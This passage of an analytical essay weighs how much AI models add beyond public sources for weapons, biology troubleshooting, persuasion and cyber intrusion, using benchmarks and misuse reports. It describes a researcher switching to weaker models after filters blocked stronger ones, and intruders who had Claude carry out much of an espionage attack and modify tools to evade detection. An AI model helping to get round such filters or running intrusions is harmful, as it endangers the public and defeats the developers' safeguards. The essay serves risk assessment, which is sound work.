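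In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked its stronger models from helping with this research, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5. The company judged the uplift to be "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design".

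"Clerical" is an odd word for helping someone think up and design a study. Anthropic presumably means that the researcher could have done the same work without Claude, only more slowly. It based this judgement on reading the messages and said that it fits what it knows of the two models' abilities, which fall short of expert biology. Anthropic has an interest in finding that its filters kept the uplift small. It also says the research was at a very early stage, so there were no experimental results to check the judgement against.

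These two cases show why the amount of help is a poor guide to uplift. Thousands of messages may have added little, while one hour with a stronger model may have added much more. Searching public sources wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because neither the application nor the study plan existed until Claude helped write it.

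## Whether AI removes the protection given by errors in published instructions

A plan put together from public sources repeats their mistakes. The motorcycle owner could have stripped a thread because one forum poster confused his units, and she had no reason to doubt him. If the instructions are for a weapon, the same kind of mistake protects other people. A reader who doesn't recognise it may lose months on something that can't work, attract attention by trying repeatedly, or injure himself before he injures anyone else. This protection is unintended, and a failed attempt can still hurt the neighbours.

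An AI model could remove the protection given by errors in published instructions without revealing any unpublished facts, by telling the reader which of two public versions to believe. How much that would matter depends on how unreliable the public material is and whether models judge it better than the reader does.

### How good the published manuals are

Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, asked whether al-Qaeda was using the web as a training camp. She found a vast amount of training literature but few organised efforts to train anyone with it, and described the internet as a "resource bank" that self-radicalised sympathisers mostly ran and used themselves. Material can be added to it without approval from anyone competent. According to Conway, Parker and Looney's literature review, *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*, researchers found a lot of incorrect information, particularly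 in the bomb-making recipes, and Stenersen concluded that the internet was closer to a "pre-school of jihad" than a university.

Readers of published instructions can't easily spot the errors in them. Salama and Hansell (2005), in *Does intent equal capability?*, noted that most studies of al-Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction had looked at what the group wanted, and that few open studies had examined whether its production instructions had any merit. They set out to assess the instructions in the group's own manuals and websites. Such an assessment takes specialist knowledge that most of the manuals' readers lack.

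Michael Kenney is sceptical for a different reason. He spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police officers and intelligence analysts about how terrorists learn. His *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) concluded that terrorists learn mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), he argues that the web carries plenty of technical knowledge but little of the know-how that comes with practice. In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), an article for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, he wrote that a knack for terrorism comes from practice and not from documents, "no matter how detailed their instructions and accurate their recipes".

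If Kenney is right, correcting every mistake in every manual would still leave most readers unable to use them. But he also says that people have to practise to become competent, and that practice exposes them to the police. This makes mistakes in the text more protective, because someone working from bad instructions has to practise more.

Other scholars disagree with the sceptics and cite plots and attacks in which people did use online guides. It is hard to settle this by counting cases, because court records leave out readers who followed a faulty recipe, got nothing and lost interest. The scholarship therefore supports the claim that errors in these manuals were common, but it does not establish what share of the steps were wrong.

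It also describes unusually bad sources. University textbooks and reputable journals contain far fewer mistakes, and Stenersen and Kenney wrote more than fifteen years ago. Errors give the most protection against people who get their instructions from other amateurs.

### What a few errors do to a long procedure

Even a low rate of error can ruin a long set of instructions. If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $q$, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance that every step is right is

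$$P(\text{all right}) = q^n$$

With 20 steps, this comes to 36 per cent when $q = 0.95$ and 82 per cent when $q = 0.99$. A model that cut the error rate from one step in twenty to one in a hundred would more than double the chance of a flawless procedure, although on average it would correct less than one step. These figures, and any that follow without a named source, are invented. They give only the chance that the text is right, so a reader without the skill to carry out the procedure gains much less.

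The formula exaggerates the protection when errors cluster. Suppose one document in ten has half its steps wrong and the other nine are perfect. Across all the documents, 5 per cent of the steps are still wrong, but a reader who picks one at random has a 90 per cent chance of a flawless procedure, so a model can add at most 10 points by steering him away from the bad one. He might avoid it without help, because a document with ten mistakes is easier to recognise as faulty than a document with one.

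Errors can also cluster in a less helpful way, when writers copy from each other. A careful reader who compares five pages and trusts the most common figure will be misled if four of them copied the same wrong one. A model trained on those pages may have learned the wrong figure for the same reason.

The protection is weaker where readers notice mistakes at once. If they can immediately spot and fix half of the errors, the effective $q$ rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and the chance of getting through all 20 steps rises from 36 to 60 per cent without AI.

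The reader can also try again. This works well if he made a mistake in following the instructions and badly if the instructions themselves are wrong, because a wrong figure is wrong on every attempt. Suppose exactly one step in twenty is wrong, each step has one plausible alternative, and the reader changes one step per attempt. He will need about ten attempts on average. If an attempt takes a day, he will finish in under two weeks, but if it takes a month he will need most of a year, and he has to stay motivated, solvent and unnoticed throughout. Starting again from a different source is quicker. Given three sets of instructions with independent errors, the chance that at least one is flawless is 74 per cent. So the protection lasts longest for procedures that are slow, expensive or dangerous to repeat.

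### Whether models can find the errors

BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) asks a model to find the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol that would make the experiment fail, while ignoring harmless changes. The protocols cover eleven common techniques. The model answers in its own words and a second model marks the answer. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores from 12.5 to 25.0 per cent for four openly available models, which are not the strongest models of 2026.

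ProtocolQA is part of a 2024 biology benchmark called LAB-Bench. Each question describes what happened when somebody followed a published protocol into which a glaring error had been inserted, and the test-taker must work out how to fix the procedure. OpenAI made 108 of the multiple-choice questions open-ended and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. A scientist at the 80th percentile got 54 per cent right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, scored 41 per cent.

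OpenAI also built TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. They then invented three realistic mistakes for each protocol and described the result of each mistake. Since the answers aren't online, a model can't recall them. Astra scored 48 per cent, while the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists was 36 per cent.

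Astra therefore did worse than good experts on well-known published protocols and better than them on unpublished ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that mostly recalls text. This may mean little, because the two tests had different experts and the 80th percentile of a group of 12 depends on the scores of two or three people. Astra also refused some questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound, the scores rose to 45 and 63 per cent, but neither comparison reversed.

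Newer benchmarks are harder and more realistic. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) has 125 new ProtocolQA questions with longer protocols, and some require the model to find the error in a published document such as a PDF. Across all the task types shared by the old and new versions, accuracy fell by 26 to 46 per cent. Laurent and colleagues also had to tell the models to name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. A biologist can pick the likely error from a list of six, but a novice given that list still doesn't know which step is wrong.

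Most of these tests use errors planted in otherwise competent protocols. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a benchmark with 2,000 such protocols, in which the researchers swapped a reagent or setting, deleted a critical step, made two steps contradict each other or left an instruction vague. It adds a second set of protocols written by teams in the iGEM synthetic-biology competition, with the teams' own mistakes, which experts found and corrected. The second set is closer to what a reader finds on the web, where the writer may have misunderstood the whole procedure.

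After finding a wrong step, a reader also has to correct it in a way that suits the steps around it. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to make 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real work. A good answer had to allow for earlier choices and later steps. Claude Opus 5 earned 59 per cent of the available marks, and the other models earned between 34 and 47 per cent. Sivakumar and colleagues work for Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, so they know this kind of work well but also have a commercial interest in it.

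These scores probably overstate how well a model would filter public instructions. In ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model is told how an experiment failed, but a reader choosing between two web pages has no failed experiment to describe yet. The source-quality questions in LABBench2 draw on 100 systematic reviews, in which experts decide which medical studies count as evidence on a question. The model is told that the experts rejected a study and has to explain why, so the questions don't test whether it can tell a good study from a bad one.

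In another respect, the scores understate the uplift. OpenAI compared Astra with scientists, but the uplift for a novice depends on what the novice would have noticed alone. If an untrained reader would catch one error in fifty, a model that catches two in five adds a great deal, even though an expert would catch more. None of these benchmarks includes results for untrained people.

### Errors that models add

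A model can also damage instructions that were right. Let $c$ be the chance that it repairs a wrong step and $f$ the chance that it spoils a correct one. After the model has gone through the text, the chance that any given step is right is

$$q' = q(1 - f) + (1 - q)c$$

With $q = 0.95$ again, and Astra's 41 per cent on ProtocolQA as a rough guess at $c$, the chance that all 20 steps are right rises from 36 to 55 per cent if the model never spoils a correct step. If it spoils 2 per cent of correct steps, the chance is 37 per cent, which is almost no gain. If it spoils 3 per cent, the chance falls to 30 per cent, and the reader would have done better to follow the published instructions unchanged.

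This happens because the text has nineteen correct steps for every wrong one, so the model has many more chances to spoil a correct step than to fix a wrong one. $f$ therefore matters more than $c$, but ProtocolQA can't measure $f$, because every question contains an error and a model that found fault with everything would not be penalized. Checkers that judge each step separately might fill this gap. *BioPRM* (2026) describes one, and warns that wrong judgements about a procedure can waste resources or lead to unsafe decisions, and that the checker's scores don't replace expert review.

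Models introduce errors. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory trial with novices, found that models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Evaluators working for Anthropic found that its models regularly made things up and were overconfident about implausible ideas.

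The overconfidence matters because a novice has little besides tone to judge an answer by. A bad forum post often comes with clues that it is wrong, such as a later objection or an author with a record of mistakes. A model presents its good and bad answers in the same fluent prose. But the manuals are no better in this respect. Conway and colleagues examined 43 instructional guides in jihadist magazines and found that the language understated the difficulty of some tasks, especially bomb-making.

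A reader who consults a model can also ask a second model, a check that a manual doesn't offer. If two models each get 5 per cent of steps wrong, independently, both will be wrong on only one step in 400. They will disagree on about one step in ten, and the reader will know to check those steps more carefully. Real models learn from much the same web pages, so their mistakes overlap and the check is weaker in practice. It would be weakest for errors that writers have copied from page to page.

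The protection given by models' own errors is probably shrinking. Torres thought that models released after his trial were less likely to invent plausible but false sequences. This is one researcher's impression of one kind of mistake, though he had more reason than most to notice it. Developers can reduce a model's mistakes with each release, whereas a mistake on a web page stays there until somebody edits it.

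### Both versions are public

A developer who checks whether a corrected procedure is already public will search for each step and find it. The developer would also have found each step of the faulty procedure, so the check gives the same result for both. The model added information about which version to believe, and searching for the steps cannot show whether that information was already public.

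Suppose ten steps of a procedure each have two versions in circulation, one right and one wrong. A reader can assemble $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different procedures from public pages, all equally available, but only one is right throughout. A model that picks that one has supplied the right choice at each of the ten steps, and that information may not be anywhere on the web.

Defence researchers in Norway treated their assessment of public weapons recipes as sensitive. Stenersen worked with scientists at FFI, the Norwegian defence research establishment, to judge the quality and effectiveness of the many recipes for weapons of mass destruction that anyone could read on jihadist forums. According to Jihadica's *New Study of Jihadi WMD Chatter* (2009), a blog post by one of her FFI colleagues, their report was exempt from public disclosure "for obvious reasons".

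An AI model can identify the better instructions without producing any hazardous content. If a user pastes in two versions of a procedure and asks which is better, the model can reply "the second", which gives a developer nothing to search for in public sources. OpenAI's 2025 rules handle this case better than such a search, because they forbid the assistant to correct harmful instructions even when the user supplied them, and choosing the right version is arguably a correction. To be effective, the rule would have to cover yes-or-no answers, because ten of them would settle ten disputed steps.

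Filtering adds little where the public sources already make the choice easy. If the right version is in a standard textbook and the wrong one is in an anonymous post, most readers will pick the textbook without a model's help. A developer could test for this by searching for both the right and wrong versions and judging whether a novice could tell them apart. This takes more work than checking whether a page exists, and it requires someone who knows which version is right.

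Refusing to correct instructions can also cause harm, because some mistakes endanger the person who follows them, and that person may be a hobbyist with an honest purpose. If the project is legitimate, the model should point out the mistake. If it is a weapon, the model can say that the whole attempt is dangerous and that the user should stop, without identifying the faulty step.

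## Whether fitting instructions to a person's situation adds anything

Even a corrected procedure has to fit the person who will use it. The factory wrote the motorcycle manual for dealers' mechanics, who had a strobe lamp, original parts and some training. The owner has none of these, so she can get stuck on a step that is correct. Her AI model can rewrite the procedure around what she does have.

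### Counting the versions

Suppose the factory has stopped making eight of the components she needs, and restorers commonly use any of four substitutes for each. The number of different motorcycles she could end up with is

$$4^8 = 65{,}536$$

Each of the 65,536 possible situations might need slightly different settings, and nobody will publish a manual for every one. A developer who searched for the exact plan a model gave her would find nothing, so under a strict public-availability test, the plan would count as new information.

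One objection is that most substitutions are trivial. Changing the brand of tyre, for example, doesn't affect the ignition timing. Other substitutions follow one published rule, such as a chart that converts one maker's spark plug numbers into another's. If the eight choices don't affect each other, 32 short notes, one for each substitute, cover all 65,536 motorcycles, and most of those notes are probably online.

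Some choices do affect each other. A freer-flowing exhaust usually needs a larger carburettor jet, the drilled nozzle that meters the fuel, and so does a freer-flowing air filter. An owner who fits both may not find the right size by looking up each one. The number of notes needed to cover every pair of substitutes is

$$\binom{8}{2} \times 4^2 = 448$$

That would make a thick but feasible book. So the figure of 65,536 shows that the finished plan is new, but not that it was hard to work out. An experienced mechanic could work it out from the notes. The owner might not know that an exhaust has anything to do with a carburettor, so she would never look for the note that connects them. To judge whether the model's plan adds anything, a developer would do better to search for the rule behind each change and ask whether this sort of reader would know to apply it.

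### Materials and equipment

It is hard to write rules for a model about adapting hazardous procedures to the materials at hand. Cooks, painters and gardeners ask every day what they can use in place of something they have run out of. A person with a dangerous project can ask in the same words and may get an answer that is in any reference book. Neither the question nor a search for the answer would reveal anything wrong, and a rule against questions about substitutes would block a great many ordinary users.

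An inventory reveals more. To get a plan fitted to her garage, a motorcycle owner has to list what is in it, and the list can show what job she is doing even if she never mentions the motorcycle. The same is true of a dangerous project, because ordinary items can together point to a purpose that no single item would. The developer of a hosted model therefore sometimes gets evidence of intent that a librarian would not. Someone who asks about one item at a time reveals less, but then the model can't warn him about how his substitutes affect each other, which is the advice he was least likely to find alone.

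A list of supplies can make a harmless person look dangerous or a dangerous person look harmless, because a farmer or hobbyist may own much the same things as someone with bad intentions. A model that treated every odd collection of supplies as a threat would wrongly suspect many farmers. OpenAI's example of the spherical bomb is easier to judge because the user says what he is building. OpenAI gives no comparable example in which the model has to infer the purpose from a list.

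Researchers have done little to measure how well models adapt procedures to the materials available. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Those with AI made their first requests sooner than those without it, but asked for the correct materials at similar rates.

### Skill

A model can also fit instructions to the reader's skills. The factory manual, written for mechanics, covers removing the carburettor in one line, but the owner needs ten. Beginners' guides fill in some of the missing steps, but are written for an average beginner. This owner already understands wiring and needs more help with tightening bolts than the guides give.

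A model can only fill the gaps that a person reports, and people are often unaware of their gaps. Someone who doesn't know she is holding a torque wrench wrong won't mention it. An expert can say exactly what she needs and get it in a sentence, so tailoring instructions to skill may help experts more than beginners, even though beginners need it more.

Tailored advice can also feel more useful than it is. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI model about relationships once a day for five days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. How competent and useful people found the model depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although personalisation did change what they were willing to share and how they felt about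 seeking advice. The study measured attitudes, so it can't show whether the tailored advice worked better.

### Fitting an argument to a person

Some people want help fitted to a target, such as a person they hope to persuade or a computer system they hope to break into. Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can give a model personal details about some participants but not others.

The early results conflicted. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found across studies with 1,788 people in total that messages ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a political experiment in which messages GPT-4 tailored on up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than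 one good generic message.

A year later, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to settle the question in favour of tailoring. They had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates with either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents were told six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters who had the facts did no better than those who didn't.

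The 81.2 per cent figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the effect of the personal facts with whatever advantage GPT-4 already had. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of tailoring, and shows a 48.7 per cent increase in the odds, which the original article reported as statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues have since found a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase, and they now say that this comparison can't establish an advantage for personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites 81.2 per cent as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but leaves out that this persuader was human.

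In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the models' replies. They put the person's starting opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models further on conversations labelled with personal data, and used a second model with access to that data to choose the most persuasive of several replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.3.

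The two results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, so their interval is wide enough to fit a small true effect. Odds on a five-point scale also can't be converted directly into points out of 100. The conversations differed too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose which argument to make, and information about the listener might help it choose well. That choice would matter less for a model that can make a dozen arguments in one conversation. Neither team tested this explanation.

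The "unpersonalised" models in the larger study also received everything the participants typed, so they could answer a person's objections without being told her age or how she voted. Conversations were more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. Tailoring may explain part of this difference, but a conversation also takes longer and includes more facts.

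Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that AI's advantage over human persuaders comes mainly from delivering a lot of information quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed.

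Tailoring can also go wrong, because a model that guesses wrongly about a person may do worse than one that doesn't guess. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people short appeals for cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals fitted the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were written for a different sort of person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the fitted appeals raised no more than the generic ones. In the second, with 642, the fitted appeals raised 13.7 per cent of the bonus and the generic ones 11.1 per cent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. In both experiments, the AI-written appeals aimed at the wrong reader were rated less persuasive than generic ones.

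These findings about persuasion don't transfer well to procedures. A strong general argument works on most listeners, and knowing a listener's age tells a persuader only a little about what will convince her. But a repair plan that needs a strobe lamp doesn't work for someone without one, so knowing whether she has the lamp can matter more than knowing six facts about her. The persuasion studies are good evidence that personal data can add little even when it feels powerful, but weak evidence about the value of suggesting a substitute for a tool the person doesn't have.

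### Fitting an attack to a computer system

Intruders also have to adapt, because software makers publish documentation for their products but no organisation publishes a full description of how it has connected and configured them. An unusual system can be hard to attack simply because few people understand it, a protection known as security through obscurity. An AI model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar product and apply it to what the intruder has found.

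In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic says that AI has made varied target systems "trivial to understand and adjust to". It is describing suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands payment not to release it. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Separately, a user whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage tailored his tools to defences by having AI agents modify them whenever security products detected them.

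Anthropic could see what these people asked Claude to do, which outsiders can't. But it had no comparison group, and it acknowledges that criminals were searching the internet for ways into networks before AI. Three hours is quick, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the same criminals would have needed without Claude. It also describes the cases as its most notable and novel rather than as typical misuse.

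A broader analysis suggests that this kind of adaptation was uncommon, at least until early 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, matching each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. About 69 per cent of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software, which people can do before choosing a victim. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, where each step depends on what the intruder finds there.

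Guru and colleagues scored every account for risk from 0 to 100, and those 54 averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Over the same period, accounts shifted somewhat from building tools to working inside networks they had already entered.

The scores add together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so an account that used Claude during a live intrusion may score higher partly by definition. Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. Nobody measured what these people could have done without Claude.

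A list of the techniques someone used is a poor guide to the help they received. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 was rated the most dangerous case, with the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques from the catalogue, and several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its operators got more than tailored advice from Claude. They had it carry out much of the attack itself and choose each next step based on what it had just found.

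## Whether AI can help when an attempt fails

People repairing something also choose each step based on the last result. Once the AI model has traced the motorcycle owner's trouble to a blocked passage in the carburettor, she cleans the passage and tries again. If the engine still won't start, she can report that result. Troubleshooting is this loop of reporting a result, getting a diagnosis, changing one thing and trying again.

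A developer who searches for a troubleshooting exchange will find nothing, because each round depends on a fact that only the user can supply, such as a dry spark plug. This doesn't show that the AI provided much uplift, since a conversation about a jammed stapler would be just as hard to find. The uplift depends on whether the user could have got from the dry plug to the right line of a workshop manual without the AI, and on how many failed attempts they would have made first.

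### What a diagnosis saves

Suppose that 20 things could be wrong and that each is equally likely. If she corrects them one at a time and makes a new attempt after each, the average number of attempts, including the one that works, is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 20}{20} = \frac{20 + 1}{2} = 10.5$$

If a diagnosis leaves only four possible causes, the average number of attempts needed to find the right one falls from 10.5 to 2.5. On a motorcycle, the eight attempts saved might have taken an afternoon. If each attempt takes three weeks, as a laboratory experiment can, the average search falls from 31.5 weeks to 7.5.

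The diagnosis can also determine whether a person succeeds at all. Someone who will give up after three failed attempts has a 15 per cent chance of finding the fault among 20 possible causes, but a 75 per cent chance if the diagnosis narrows them to four.

This model assumes that there is exactly one fault, that it is on the list, that she corrects it properly when she reaches it, and that each attempt shows clearly whether the correction worked. It also assumes that the diagnosis is right. Let $r$ be the chance that the real fault is among the four suspects. If it isn't, she wastes four attempts and then searches the other 16 causes, which takes 12.5 attempts in all. The average becomes

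$$2.5r + 12.5(1 - r) = 12.5 - 10r$$

A diagnosis that is right half the time still cuts the search from 10.5 attempts to 7.5. The saving disappears only when $r$ falls to 0.2, the rate she would get by picking four causes at random. So a mediocre adviser is useful as long as she goes back to the other causes when the advice fails. A novice who trusts the model too much might instead keep trying variations on the four wrong causes.

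Two faults at once are much harder to fix than one. If she changes one thing at a time and puts it back when the engine doesn't start, she will never succeed. There are 190 possible pairs to try.

The figure of 10.5 also assumes a searcher with no experience and no guide. A mechanic would start with the most likely cause. Even a novice could do well with a published fault-finding chart. If each yes-or-no check ruled out half the remaining causes, four or five checks would find one fault among 20. Looking at the plug is one such check, because it separates fuel problems from most others. A model adds little where a good chart exists, but it could add much more where nobody has written one, or where many different mistakes produce the same poor result.

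### The Virology Capabilities Test

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test of such cases released in 2025. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, and nearly six on average, many of whom it met at an academic conference. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then had non-experts try the questions with web search and removed those they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

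Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Four to ten statements follow, and a test-taker earns credit only by choosing every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Researchers use the methods in the test every day for ordinary work, so a high score shows skill in troubleshooting, not knowledge of weapons.

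SecureBio then gave experts questions in their stated areas of expertise, and the experts averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent, and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median expert, came out in February 2024, more than a year before the comparison was published.

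Scores have kept rising, though more slowly. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and beat every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In September OpenAI reported 55.8 per cent for Astra, or 63.1 per cent if refusals count as correct answers. The models may be approaching the highest score the test allows, which could be well below 100 per cent. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and the key may be wrong on some of them.

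The experts' low score of 22 per cent is partly due to the test conditions. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, whereas SecureBio describes virologists taking this sort of problem to several colleagues. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models are on a par with teams of top virologists, so consulting colleagues may close most of the gap between a lone expert and a model. SecureBio similarly explains the gap by saying that the models have absorbed the consensus of many specialists from papers, forums and patents.

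For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio had non-experts search the web for the answers and in effect kept only the questions whose answers they couldn't find. A model that answers the remaining questions is therefore giving a non-expert something that a web search didn't, which makes the VCT a much more direct measure of help beyond public sources than a test of textbook facts. But the pieces of an answer may still be scattered across the web, where a more patient or better-trained searcher could put them together.

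*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use AI models. On the VCT, the first group scored 5.1 per cent and the second scored 27.7 per cent, slightly above the experts. The 5.1 per cent was bound to be low, because SecureBio had removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching. The 22.6-point gain therefore applies to problems that novices can't solve by searching the web, and would presumably be smaller across everything that goes wrong in a laboratory.

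The novices also did worse than o3, which had scored 43.8 per cent without human help, even though they had access to it. Some of the good advice available to them did not make it into their answers.

### What the questions leave out

More of the AI's help would probably be lost in a real laboratory. A virologist who writes a VCT question has already recognised that something went wrong, and knows which details matter and includes them. A novice may not notice the problem. The motorcycle owner would notice if her engine didn't start, but she could ride for months with the ignition timing slightly off, thinking that all old motorcycles run that way.

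A beginner also has to describe what she noticed. "The spark is good and the plug is dry" takes a mechanic most of the way to the answer, while "it won't go" leaves all 20 causes open. SecureBio anticipated this objection and replied that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where she gets stuck, and that the test covers the problems where virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced help. This is a fair explanation of how she reaches the difficult step, but it does less to show that she can describe her failure usefully once she is there.

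Conversation and photographs can make up for some of this. A conversation allows follow-up questions, such as whether the plug is dry, which a test of single questions does not. A photograph can show a detail that the person taking it doesn't know is important. About two-thirds of the VCT questions include an image, but experts chose those images.

The answer format also helps the test-taker. A list of four to ten statements narrows the search, much as a diagnosis narrows 20 causes to four, while someone at a bench gets no list. The questions also end with the diagnosis, so nobody has to carry out the correction and return with the next result. The VCT measures only the part of the troubleshooting loop where a model needs the least from the person.

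### Other tests of troubleshooting

Government testers have reached a similar result in their own tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, states that the best systems are up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments. That percentage is relative to the experts' score, so if the experts scored 30 per cent, a model that was 90 per cent better would score 57 per cent. "Up to" means that the figure describes the best result, not a typical one.

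AISI treats troubleshooting as a separate skill because, in its view, knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give. AISI also did laboratory work with novices, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its conclusion that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model. This conclusion doesn't show how much the AI helped, because that depends on how many novices would have succeeded with the internet alone. In the trial that Torres helped to run, AI gave novices no significant uplift.

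OpenAI made troubleshooting central to its assessment of Astra. It hypothesizes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. That is close to what Ouagrham-Gormley argues, but OpenAI concludes that a model which supplies those skills would be dangerous. Besides the VCT and its two tests based on laboratory protocols, it uses 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions that it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field, as the British laser builders did. For others, only people who have tried the procedure themselves are likely to know the answer.

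On those 60 questions, the most common answer among experts was right 80 per cent of the time. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it refused or only partly answered many of the questions, and its score rises to 90 per cent if all of those count as correct. Astra passed the company's warning thresholds on three of the four tests with that adjustment and on two without it. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known threats. It describes this as a precaution and says further laboratory studies may change its assessment.

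The adjusted figure better reflects what someone could get from the model after getting past its refusals, while the unadjusted figure is closer to what an ordinary user gets. A developer who wants to know the uplift from a hosted model needs both figures and some idea of how often people get past the refusals.

### Strangers on a forum

Before chatbots, a professional who got stuck asked colleagues who knew her project. An amateur often had only strangers to ask, but many of them will diagnose a failure for free on forums for motorcycles, electronics or home brewing. If their help counts as public, the availability test would allow a lot of troubleshooting.

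Strangers take longer than a chatbot to diagnose a failure. If a diagnosis takes six questions and answers, and a stranger replies once a day, the owner waits about a week for help she could get from a chatbot in ten minutes. That delay matters a lot when each attempt takes an hour but much less when each takes three weeks, so speed is not the main thing a chatbot adds to slow laboratory work.

An exchange on a forum is also visible to moderators, other members and the police, and readers can often look up what else the person has asked. They can ask what the project is for, ignore the post or report it. Few people would help a stranger fix a weapon, and the person asking can't know in advance who is reading.

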